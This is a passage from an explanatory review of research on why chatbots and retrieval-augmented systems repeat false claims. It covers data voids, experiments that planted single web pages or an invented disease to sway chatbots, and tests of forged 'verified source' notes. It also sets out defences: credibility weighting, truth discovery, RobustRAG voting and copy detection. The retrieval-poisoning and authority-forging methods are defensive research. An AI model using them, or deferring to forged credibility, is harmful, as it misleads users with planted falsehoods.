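AI summaries above the search results did worse than either chatbots or links. They still debunked most of the narratives overall, though Google's were mostly right and Bing's were mostly wrong. Part of that difference may come from which questions each engine summarized, because Google showed a summary for all but three and Bing for fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare. The comparison with search engines also has a weakness, because one of the four was the Russian engine Yandex and the total doesn't show how many of the 18 failures were Yandex's.

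All of these tools searched the same web, with the same number of false pages, so the differences between them must come from what each retrieved and how it used the results. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish, so someone searching only in English would have missed it. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

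Voids also matter more now because chatbots refuse fewer questions. NewsGuard's regular audits found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, The Decoder reports. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained web search. In 2024, they answered 69% of questions and repeated false claims in 18/69, or 26%, of those answers. Answering every question at that rate would have raised the overall figure from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the rise. The questions that chatbots used to refuse were probably also the ones with the least reliable coverage, which would explain some of the rest.

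*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They repeated the disinformation in only 3% of all answers and left the reader unsure in 16%. The gap fits the data-void account, since one reliable page seems to help a lot, as it did in several of Full Fact's cases. But fact-checkers may pick prominent claims that newspapers have also covered, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point difference.

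### When one page is enough

The clearest evidence for the data-void account comes from people who planted the claims themselves and therefore know how few pages there were.

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Germain had made it all up, but ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were soon repeating it. Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, did much the same with an invented update to Google's ranking system. Nobody else had written about either subject, so no other source contradicted the false claims.

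Four documents were enough for chatbots to present a made-up disease as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Two blog posts appeared on 15 March 2024, and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) followed on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). The lead author didn't exist, and one paper thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Even so, several popular chatbots told users with those symptoms that they might have the disease, as Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* and Smithsonian Magazine report.

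These are demonstrations, and nobody reports the ones that fail. Guerra and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which they invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro three questions about each claim, one excited, one neutral and one skeptical. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. The table shows how this depended on where the page was published.

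| Location of the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site that Google indexes automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One page was often enough for a model to repeat a false claim, but only if search engines could find it. A lack of other coverage doesn't help a propagandist whose page isn't indexed. This gives some support to the view that false claims win because there are many of them, since a network with many sites has more chances of getting a page indexed.

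Planted claims succeeded most often when they were tied to a recent event and least often on conspiracy questions, perhaps because models respond more cautiously to loaded wording. Asking in a skeptical tone hardly reduced the planted page's chances of appearing. Among answers that cited or used the page, however, 41% carried a warning after a skeptical question, compared with 16% after a neutral one. Adding statistics, citations and a summary to the page made no detectable difference.

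The 31% includes answers that only listed the page as a source or warned about it. The chatbot cited or used the page without any warning in 109 answers (22%), which is closer to what a propagandist would want.

Guerra and colleagues didn't run a matching test on well-covered topics, so their experiment shows that one page can influence a chatbot's answers when little else exists, but not that it would fail elsewhere. The one hint that it might comes from a nonsensical claim about a nail company, which they attached to the Epstein files while news outlets were covering them heavily. That page surfaced in one of nine answers. They also never planted more than one page per claim. Separating the two explanations would require varying the numbers of false and reliable pages on the same topic. Ten false pages against ten reliable ones should mislead a chatbot about as often as one against one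 if the false share is what matters, and more often if the number of false pages matters in itself.

### The share that reaches the model

The planted claims succeeded with a total of one to four pages. Pravda published 3.6 million articles a year, yet chatbots did not cite it on the famous claims in Alyukov and colleagues' test. The number of false pages on the web is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot will say, and the proportion of false pages among those it retrieves can matter more.

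The share of false pages among those a model reads can differ greatly from the share on the web. If a search engine merges 1,000 copies of a false story into one result and also returns four reliable pages, the false share of what the model reads is 20%, even if it is over 99% on the web. The false share can also be higher in the search results than on the web when a user's wording matches only pages that make the false claim. A search for "company X filter rash" might return both the articles and the corrections, while "company X rash cover-up" might return only pages that allege a cover-up, which creates a void without anyone publishing or deleting a page.

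The number of false claims can matter as well as their share of the coverage. In the experiments on retrieved documents, an opposing page in the prompt weakened the effect of repetition but didn't always remove it.

A source's share of the available text matters in training too, especially in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of all web data in some smaller languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

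Governments can also raise their share of the coverage by suppressing opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open multilingual model, points out that Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the state on certain subjects, including LGBT rights. Russian-language pages on those subjects therefore lean towards the official view even when the state didn't write them. A blocklist of propaganda sites would leave such pages in the training data, so the model's developers also filter Russian text by topic.

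## Does it help to weight sources by credibility?

A simple count makes eight reprints of an unchecked interview look stronger than a laboratory test and a clinic's report that correct it. Source weighting gives documents more influence when their sources are estimated to be more reliable, so it could let the test and the report outweigh the eight reprints. A RAG system can use reliability estimates to rank documents, label them for the model, or weight votes when it combines several answers.

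### Ranking by type of source

In the method that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, each type of source has a fixed rating λ. The system multiplies this rating by the document's similarity to the query:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Here *s* is the type of source that published document *d*. The rating is 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news outlets, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system first fetches three times as many documents as the model will read, so a page from a highly rated source can move up even if it matches the query less closely.

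The table applies the formula to three pages about company X's filter. The result depends on whether the website with the rash story counts as a blog or as an established news outlet.

| Page | Similarity | Score if the website is a blog | Score if it is a news outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article blaming the filter | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Laboratory's test | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Clinic's report | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

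If all eight articles came from blogs and no other page moved up, a model that receives five pages would get both corrections and three of the articles. If all eight came from news outlets, it would get five articles and no corrections, the same as without weighting.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. Across ten queries, the share of top-five results that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%. This doesn't show that the results became more accurate, because a false page can still be on topic. A source's type doesn't reveal a page's topic, so the gain probably arose because the on-topic pages in this collection tended to come from highly rated types of source.

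The misleading documents' share of the top five results fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 of 50 slots to 14). It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This was an easy test, because all the misleading documents were honestly labeled as AI-generated text or users' posts. When the researchers gave such documents labels that suggested more credibility, the method had more difficulty ranking them lower.

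### Labels for the model to read

Ranking determines which documents the model receives, but not how much weight it gives each one. Schuster and colleagues found that models already tend to favour institutional sources over individuals. Repetition can override that preference, but explicit credibility labels might strengthen it.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, marked each document in the prompt as having high, medium or low credibility. They rated its relevance *R* and its source *S* from 1 to 3 and took its age *T* into account:

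credibility = min(max(*R* − ⌊*T*/threshold⌋, 1), *S*)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Suppose a highly relevant article from a reliable source is five weeks old, and news on its subject stays current for a month. Its credibility is min(3 − 1, 3) = 2, or medium. The label can never be higher than the source's own rating.

Pan and colleagues tested the labels on 480 four-option news quiz questions, using a mix of real articles and AI-written fakes. They also trained some models on examples that explained how to reach the right answer from labelled documents. The table shows accuracy when three quarters of the articles were fake.

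| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 41% | not trained |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the fakes made the models do slightly worse than chance. Labels alone helped some models and barely affected others, while training helped all three models that received it. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models use such labels. The researchers also knew which sources to rate low, as a real system would not, because they had produced the fakes themselves.

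Somebody or something has to produce the labels in practice. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate them from the retrieved documents alone, on the assumption that a credible document resembles most of the others. They imagine an unseen "true" document and estimate how far each real one is from it. If *δ*₁₂ is the squared distance between the embeddings of documents 1 and 2, and so on, document 1's squared distance from the true document is

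½(*δ*₁₂ + *δ*₁₃ − *δ*₂₃)

A source's credibility score is 1 divided by its distance from the true document. Suppose two articles blaming the filter are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.9 from the laboratory's page. Each article's distance from the true document is ½(0.1 + 0.9 − 0.9), or 0.05, which gives a score of 20. The laboratory's distance is ½(0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1), or 0.85, which gives a score of about 1.2. Each article therefore scores about 17 times as high as the laboratory's page, even though the laboratory's test refutes both articles.

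The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that errors in different documents are independent, while copies repeat the same errors. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It may be rare across all searches but still common on obscure topics, where a few false pages can make up most of the coverage.

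On ordinary question sets, CrEst's labels usually helped. They raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things. Gemma 7B improved from 42.7% to 73.8% on real search questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA. These sets mainly test whether a model can find the answer among distracting documents, which is easier than rejecting a falsehood that most of the documents repeat.

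A model could also compare the retrieved documents with its stored knowledge. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to handle conflicts between the two without rating sources, and to reply "I don't know" when neither contains the answer.

During training, ERA makes two estimates of whether an answer has support, one from the question alone and one from the question with the retrieved passages. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

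*κ* = *s*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*s*₂

where *s* is the supported share, *u* is the unsupported share, and the numbers 1 and 2 refer to stored knowledge and to the passages. If stored knowledge gives *s* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.1, and the passages give *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, then *κ* is 0.42 + 0.02, or 0.44. Training puts more weight on examples with high conflict, provided that the estimate from the passages is fairly certain.

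Shin and colleagues scored models on both answering and abstaining. ERA scored 0.545 with Qwen3 8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for the best alternative. The Llama model abstained on 76% of the questions with no available answer, up from 60%. The Qwen model abstained on only 41%, down from 48%, so its higher score came from better answers.

ERA wouldn't help much with the filter. A model that had no training text about company X is almost entirely uncertain before it is given the passages. If its supported and unsupported shares are both 0.05, *κ* can't exceed 0.05, however wrong the articles are.

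### Estimating truth and reliability together

A list of reliable sources would help a system find true answers, and a list of true answers would help it find reliable sources. Truth discovery is a family of methods that start with neither and estimate both. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and accept the answer with the highest total.
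3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, and turn the score into a new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions, a suitable weight is 2*w* − 1, where *w* is the source's score. A source that matches the accepted answers half the time, as random guessing would on average, gets a weight of zero. In the table, the right answer to all four questions is yes.

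| Source | Answers to questions 1–4 | Score after round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes, yes | 75% | 0.5 | 100% |
| B | yes, yes, yes, yes | 75% | 0.5 | 100% |
| C | yes, no, no, no | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| D | no, yes, no, no | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| E | no, no, yes, no | 50% | 0 | 25% |

In round 1, the majority is right on the first three questions and wrong on the fourth, where C, D and E all answer no. But A and B have agreed with the majority more often, so they have higher weights in round 2, and their answer to the fourth question prevails. The final scores match each source's true accuracy, although the algorithm was not given any of the correct answers.

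Now suppose one publisher runs C, D and E and gives all three the same text. Each is still right on one question out of four.

| Source | Answers to questions 1–4 | Score after round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes, yes, yes, yes | 25% | −0.5 | 25% |
| C, D and E | yes, no, no, no | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The three sites win every vote in round 1, which gives them perfect scores. The accurate sources get negative weights, so their support now counts against an answer. More rounds don't change the result. The number of mistakes is the same as before, and the algorithm drops from four right answers to one only because the mistakes now fall on the same questions.

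*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of loop in a system called RA-RAG. For each question, a model gives one answer per source, using only that source's documents. The system changes an answer to "I don't know" if the documents don't support it, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then estimates each source's reliability from a set of test questions and uses the estimates to weight the sources' votes on new questions.

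In one case, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018 and one to November 2017. A plain majority vote picked 2018. RA-RAG correctly picked 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 26% and 32% and that of the third at 89%.

Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down its list until it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the amount of text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance gave an accuracy of 68.9%, because a reliable source may have published nothing on the question.

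RA-RAG also did well in a test with nine simulated sources, some of them hostile and right only 10% of the time. A plain majority vote did much worse once more than four were hostile, while RA-RAG declined less. But the simulation gave each source its own accuracy and coverage and didn't model sources copying from each other. Such copying caused the algorithm in the second table to fail.

Using real claims, Hwang and colleagues estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by searching Google News for each claim.

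| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| News account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, especially for Politician A. However, the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged the politicians' claims, and there was plenty of other coverage. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references to compare.

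### Limiting what one bad page can do

Voting can also protect a system that has no information about its sources. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can change only its own group's answer.

For multiple-choice questions, this can guarantee that an attacker won't change the answer. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker controls one. If six of the other nine lead to "safe" and three to "harmful", the attacker can only make the vote six to four. In general, when an attacker controls *b* passages, the winning answer is secure if it leads by more than *b* votes among the rest. With two malicious passages and a five-to-three vote among the other eight, the attacker can force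 a tie, so there is no guarantee.

Open-ended answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest." One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, keeps the keywords found in enough of them, and has the model write a final answer from those. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a keyword within a page.

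Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 100 recent news questions, with ten passages each. On the multiple-choice version, RobustRAG answered 81% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 71% correctly with any single malicious passage. With short free-form answers, the figures were 71% and 38%. When the researchers planted one false passage, an ordinary RAG system gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions, compared with 15% for RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as the ordinary system.

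The guarantee for free-form answers fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful passages have to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. The filter story doesn't meet this condition, because eight of the ten pages blame the filter. The keyword version could make things worse. With ten answers and the standard settings, it drops any keyword that appears in only one answer, so it would discard the clinic's finding about detergent.

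### Who sets the ratings, and who loses?

Any fixed rating reflects somebody's judgement. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their own ratings and don't claim these are the best. On four of their queries, narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 0.65 to 0.25 reduced the gain in on-topic results from 30 percentage points to 5. A chatbot company that adopted such a scale, or bought ratings from a firm such as NewsGuard, would give whoever set the ratings influence over its answers.

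Truth discovery rates sources by how well they agree with the majority, instead of using a human rater. It may still depend on human judgement, though. RA-RAG probably did well on the politicians partly because Google News returned articles by fact-checkers and reporters who had already looked into the claims.

Weighting by credibility puts small publishers at more of a disadvantage. Suppose a chemist finds a real contaminant in a new filter and reports it on a personal blog. With a similarity of 0.86 and a rating of 0.50, the post scores 0.43. An older government page that calls filtered water safe has a similarity of only 0.60, but its rating of 0.90 gives it a score of 0.54, so it ranks higher. Hwang and colleagues object to labels based on reputation because they don't suit little-known sources and because a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy.

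The chemist does no better under their own method. If the blog's first claim contradicts every other source, the blog matches none of the accepted answers and scores 0%. A source that has agreed with the others on 19 questions can disagree on the twentieth and still score 95%. Truth discovery therefore penalizes a newcomer much more than an established source for reporting a new finding. RA-RAG wouldn't read the blog at all if four higher-rated sources had information about the filter.

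Labelling low-rated documents instead of removing them partly solves this problem, because the model's answer can still include the chemist's finding as unconfirmed. It also worked better in Pan and colleagues' test with fake news, where GPT-3.5 answered 41% of questions correctly with labelled documents of every rating and 29% when the researchers removed the low-rated ones. A document's label can't be higher than its relevance rating, so some of the removed documents may have been true but rated low for relevance.

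Ratings do little about data voids. If the only page on a subject is AI-generated, multiplying its similarity by 0.30 lowers its score, but the page still ranks first. A minimum rating would exclude it and let the chatbot reply that it had found no reliable source, but a minimum set too high would also exclude the chemist.

### Forged credibility

A page can claim more authority than it has. In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra, in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested what happens when a note in the prompt attributes a wrong answer to a "verified source". They used trivia questions that the models had answered correctly without the note. In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of these answers to the wrong answer.

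| Model | Correct answers that changed to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

In all five open models, a note worded as a hesitant suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one presented as coming from a "verified" source changed the most. Gemini's result shows that a capable model doesn't have to follow the note, but Kumar and Chopra can't explain why it differed from the others because they had no access to its internal workings.

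Developers already train models not to agree with users just to please them, but that doesn't seem to solve this problem. GPT-5.4's error rate fell by 3 percentage points when a user who claimed to be an expert gave the wrong answer, but rose by 34.5 points when a verified source gave it. Grok 4.20's error rate rose by 0.8 and 79.6 points, respectively.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues worried that models gave too little weight to credibility labels, but Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that many newer models follow them too readily. The tasks differ, because Pan and colleagues labelled competing documents, while Kumar and Chopra added one endorsement and no evidence against it. Still, teaching a model to follow labels gives attackers a reason to write their own. A safer design would store the ratings outside the documents, look them up by web address and ignore any claim of verification on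 the page. This wouldn't help if an attacker took over a reputable site.

Kumar and Chopra also weakened the effect by editing a model's internal activity to remove a pattern linked to source endorsements. Qwen3.5's rate of agreement with the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but Gemma 4's fell only from 58.7% to 55.8%. They didn't check whether the altered models still accepted correct information from sources, which is the purpose of retrieval.

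### When an official source repeats a debunked claim

A page can be misleading even when its source is labeled accurately. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had previously told readers that studies showed no link. In the new version, it called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines.

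The CDC had no new study that showed a link between vaccines and autism. A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine made the idea widely known, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues studied 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had received that vaccine. No study can rule out every effect, however small, so under the CDC's new standard almost any claim that something is harmless would be "not evidence-based".

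Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's ratings would still give the CDC page a credibility of 0.90 after its message changed. The weighting, which had helped to keep the false claim out of the results, would therefore help to put it at the top. With a similarity of 0.85, the page would score 0.77. A newspaper's fact-check with the same similarity would score 0.64, and a statement from a doctors' association 0.60. A journal article could outscore the CDC page only if its similarity were above 0.81, which is less likely for a technical text than for a page written to answer the public's question.

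The page's old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", also remained, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. A system that divides pages into passages could therefore retrieve only the heading or only the text that undermines it.

Researchers could measure the effect on chatbots by placing the old and new versions of the page in otherwise identical prompts. The models' extensive stored knowledge about vaccines should limit the effect somewhat. But the models Kumar and Chopra tested could also answer the trivia questions correctly on their own, and most of them often changed their answers to match a single note.

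Truth discovery would be slow to react to such a change. If the CDC had matched the accepted answer on 190 of 200 test questions, one changed answer would lower its score from 95% to 94.5%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG updates its ratings only from time to time, and that a reliable source can suddenly start publishing false information, for example after a hack. Their method lets developers define a source narrowly, so a system could rate the CDC's vaccine pages separately from its pages on food poisoning, but it would need enough test questions about vaccines and a new estimate soon after the change.

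A vote among several sources works better than a ranking in this case. If the CDC is one of four highly rated sources and the other three still report no link, they outvote it. That works only if the three reached their conclusions independently. If two of them were state health departments that copied the CDC's new text, the vote would be three to one in favour of the change.

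## Does it help to count origins instead of documents?

If two state health departments copied the CDC's new text on vaccines, a system that recognised the copying could count all three pages as one source, however reputable they are. The count against the one source that disagreed would then be one to one instead of three to one. But web pages seldom show who copied whom.

### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

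Database researchers worked on this problem long before today's chatbots. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) look for sources that make the same mistakes in order to detect copying. Careful sources often agree on the right answer without copying, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake when a question has many wrong answers.

Suppose two websites list who wrote each book. Each site makes errors in 20% of the entries it compiles itself (ε), every book has 100 possible wrong author lists (*n*), and a site that copies takes 80% of its entries from the other (*c*). By Bayes' rule, each book that both sites list changes the odds that one copied the other.

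| What the two sites list | Odds of copying are multiplied by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | *c*/(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | *cn*/ε + (1 − *c*) | 400.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − *c* | 0.2 |

If the probability of copying starts at 20%, it rises to 34% when the sites agree on four books and all four shared answers are correct. If one of those answers is wrong, it rises to 99.4%.

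This works only if there are many ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400.2, and the probability in the last example would be 64%. Eight articles all blaming company X's filter are therefore weak evidence of copying. The evidence would be much stronger if all eight gave the customer's age as 54 when it was 45. Even an unusual mistake can arise twice independently, as "vegetative electron microscopy" probably did. One extension of the method gives less weight to common mistakes.

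The method requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is also what it is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sites copied and estimating which answers are right. In their example, five sites list where five computer scientists work. Only site 1 is always right, and sites 4 and 5 copied from site 3, with some errors.

| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
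|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

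A simple majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. In its first round, the method assigns a high probability of copying to sites that often agree, 87% for sites 1 and 2 and 99% for each pair among sites 3, 4 and 5. It then gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers and chooses an answer for each researcher. Sites 1 and 2 share no mistakes when checked against those answers, so their probability of copying drops to 18%. The probability stays high for sites 3, 4 and 5 because they do share mistakes.

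A copier keeps part of its vote because it may have found some of its answers itself. If copying is certain and *c* is 0.8, the first site counts as 1 vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.2², or 0.04. The three sites that place Halevy in Washington together have about 1.25 votes, so Google wins with 1.85. For Carey, BEA still wins, with 1.25 votes against one each for Irvine and AT&T. The full method also estimates how accurate each site is, which gives site 1 more weight. By the fourth round, it gets all five researchers right.

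By the same arithmetic, eight articles that had certainly copied one another would count as 1.25 votes against company X's filter, so the two votes from the laboratory and the clinic would outweigh them.

Truth discovery, which estimates answers and source reliability together, failed in the earlier example because three sites with the same text won every vote in the first round. Dong and colleagues check for copying from the start to prevent this. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a simple vote.

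The researchers also tried the method on listings of 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the author lists for 100 books against the covers. A simple vote among the stores was right for 71% of those books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, checking for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Also treating similar spellings as partial agreement brought it to 89%. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58%, so being copied often was a poor sign of accuracy.

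An attacker can still get past the method. In another simulation, 1,000 liars who copied every answer from a lead liar among them could not plant a single false answer among 25 ordinary sources. But when each copier filled in half of its other answers at random, six liars were enough, because they looked independent. Four were enough when the lead liar was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers. Planting five false answers that way took more than 700 liars. The method is therefore better at catching a network that lies often than one that lies about a single product.

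Two other clues can help identify copying. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a site has probably copied part of its data if it is much more or less accurate on the entries it shares with another site than on the rest. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a later method that uses each source's update history to flag as possible copiers the sites that keep changing their entries soon after another site does.

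### Removing copies before the model reads them

News articles don't come as tables of answers, so Metales and colleagues look for copying in the text itself. Their filter sits between a stream of news reports and a language model that acts as a judge of each claim:

1. When a report arrives, software compares it with earlier ones, using the same detector as in their survey of copied news.
2. It puts reports with nearly the same text into one copy chain.
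3. It shows the judge the earliest report from each chain, up to ten reports in all.
4. The judge decides whether the claim is true, and decides again if the evidence it sees changes.
5. If the judge accepts the claim, a second, small model trains on it.

They first tested this in a simulation of 30 days of news with 500 true claims and 171 lies. One, two or three independent chains reported each true claim, and half had only one. Each lie had one original report and ten word-for-word copies. In this version, the researchers simulated whether the software recognised each copy instead of having it read text. It had a 92% chance of recognising each one, the success rate they had measured on lightly edited reprints.

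| Judge | Copied lies accepted: all reports | Copied lies accepted: one per chain | Truths accepted: all reports | Truths accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 (14B) | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The filter lowered the acceptance rate for lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model usually accepts a claim from a single report, so removing the other ten changes little.

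Even with the filter, every judge accepted at least about a third of the copied lies. Without the filter, a hypothetical judge that was right 90% of the time accepted only 12% of them, along with 90% of the truths. A better judge would therefore help more than a better count, but nobody knows how to build one for claims about unknown people.

#### Why counting chains isn't enough

Without the judge, a rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every copied lie, since each had eleven, but only a quarter of the truths. A rule that required two chains instead let in 57% of the copied lies and half of the truths.

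The 57% follows from the detector's error rate. The detector recognises each copy with a probability of 0.92, so it recognises all ten with a probability of 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one copy escapes and looks like a second source:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

An attacker can improve these odds by publishing more copies. With 20 copies, the probability that at least one escapes detection is 81%. The rule also rejects every true claim that has only one source, such as the chemist's report of a contaminant. A judge limits both problems because it can reject a false claim with two apparent sources and accept a true claim with only one.

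#### Copies in new words

The detector can't recognise articles that a language model has rewritten, so the filter had no effect on reworded lies. In the simulation, phi4 accepted 67% of them with or without the filter.

Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on what a rewrite usually keeps. A reporter who investigates an event separately tends to find another witness or a different figure, while a model that rewrites an article mostly keeps the names and numbers it was given. The entity-novelty test lists the names, dates, amounts and quotations in two reports on a similar subject and calculates

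novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If the result is below 0.4, the later report counts as a copy under the test. Suppose a rewrite of the rash story contains ten such items, eight of which appear in the original. Its novelty is 0.2, so it joins the original's chain. If another reporter interviews a second customer and a dermatologist, and seven of the ten items in that report are new, its novelty is 0.7 and it starts its own chain.

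The test detected 91% of rewrites by phi4, 90% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% by Llama 3.2. It wrongly flagged only one of the 100 pairs of independent reports that the researchers had labelled by hand. When phi4 was told to add invented details so that its rewrites looked like original reporting, the test detected 74% of them. A much older technique, comparing the reports' distinctive words, separated the ordinary rewrites from the independent articles about as well.

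The test is worse at detecting a shared source when human journalists have done the rewriting. It recognised only 11 (17%) of the 63 hand-labelled pairs that shared a source. A journalist who reworks a press release usually adds a local name or a figure, which raises the novelty score even though the main claim has the same origin. The original detector did better on these pairs because some of the articles kept long passages unchanged.

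The test also doesn't account for what a report says about the names in it. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same item. A short fact-check of the rash story might mention only the company, the customer and the local news site, all of which appear in the original article. Its novelty would be zero, so the filter would discard it and show the judge the earlier, false report. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a contradiction from a repetition, but they didn't measure how often it discards corrections.

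#### A test on real articles

In a second experiment, Metales and colleagues inserted the claims into 15,084 real or rewritten news articles and ran both detectors on the text. The table gives the share of claims that two judges accepted.

| Claims | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
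| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

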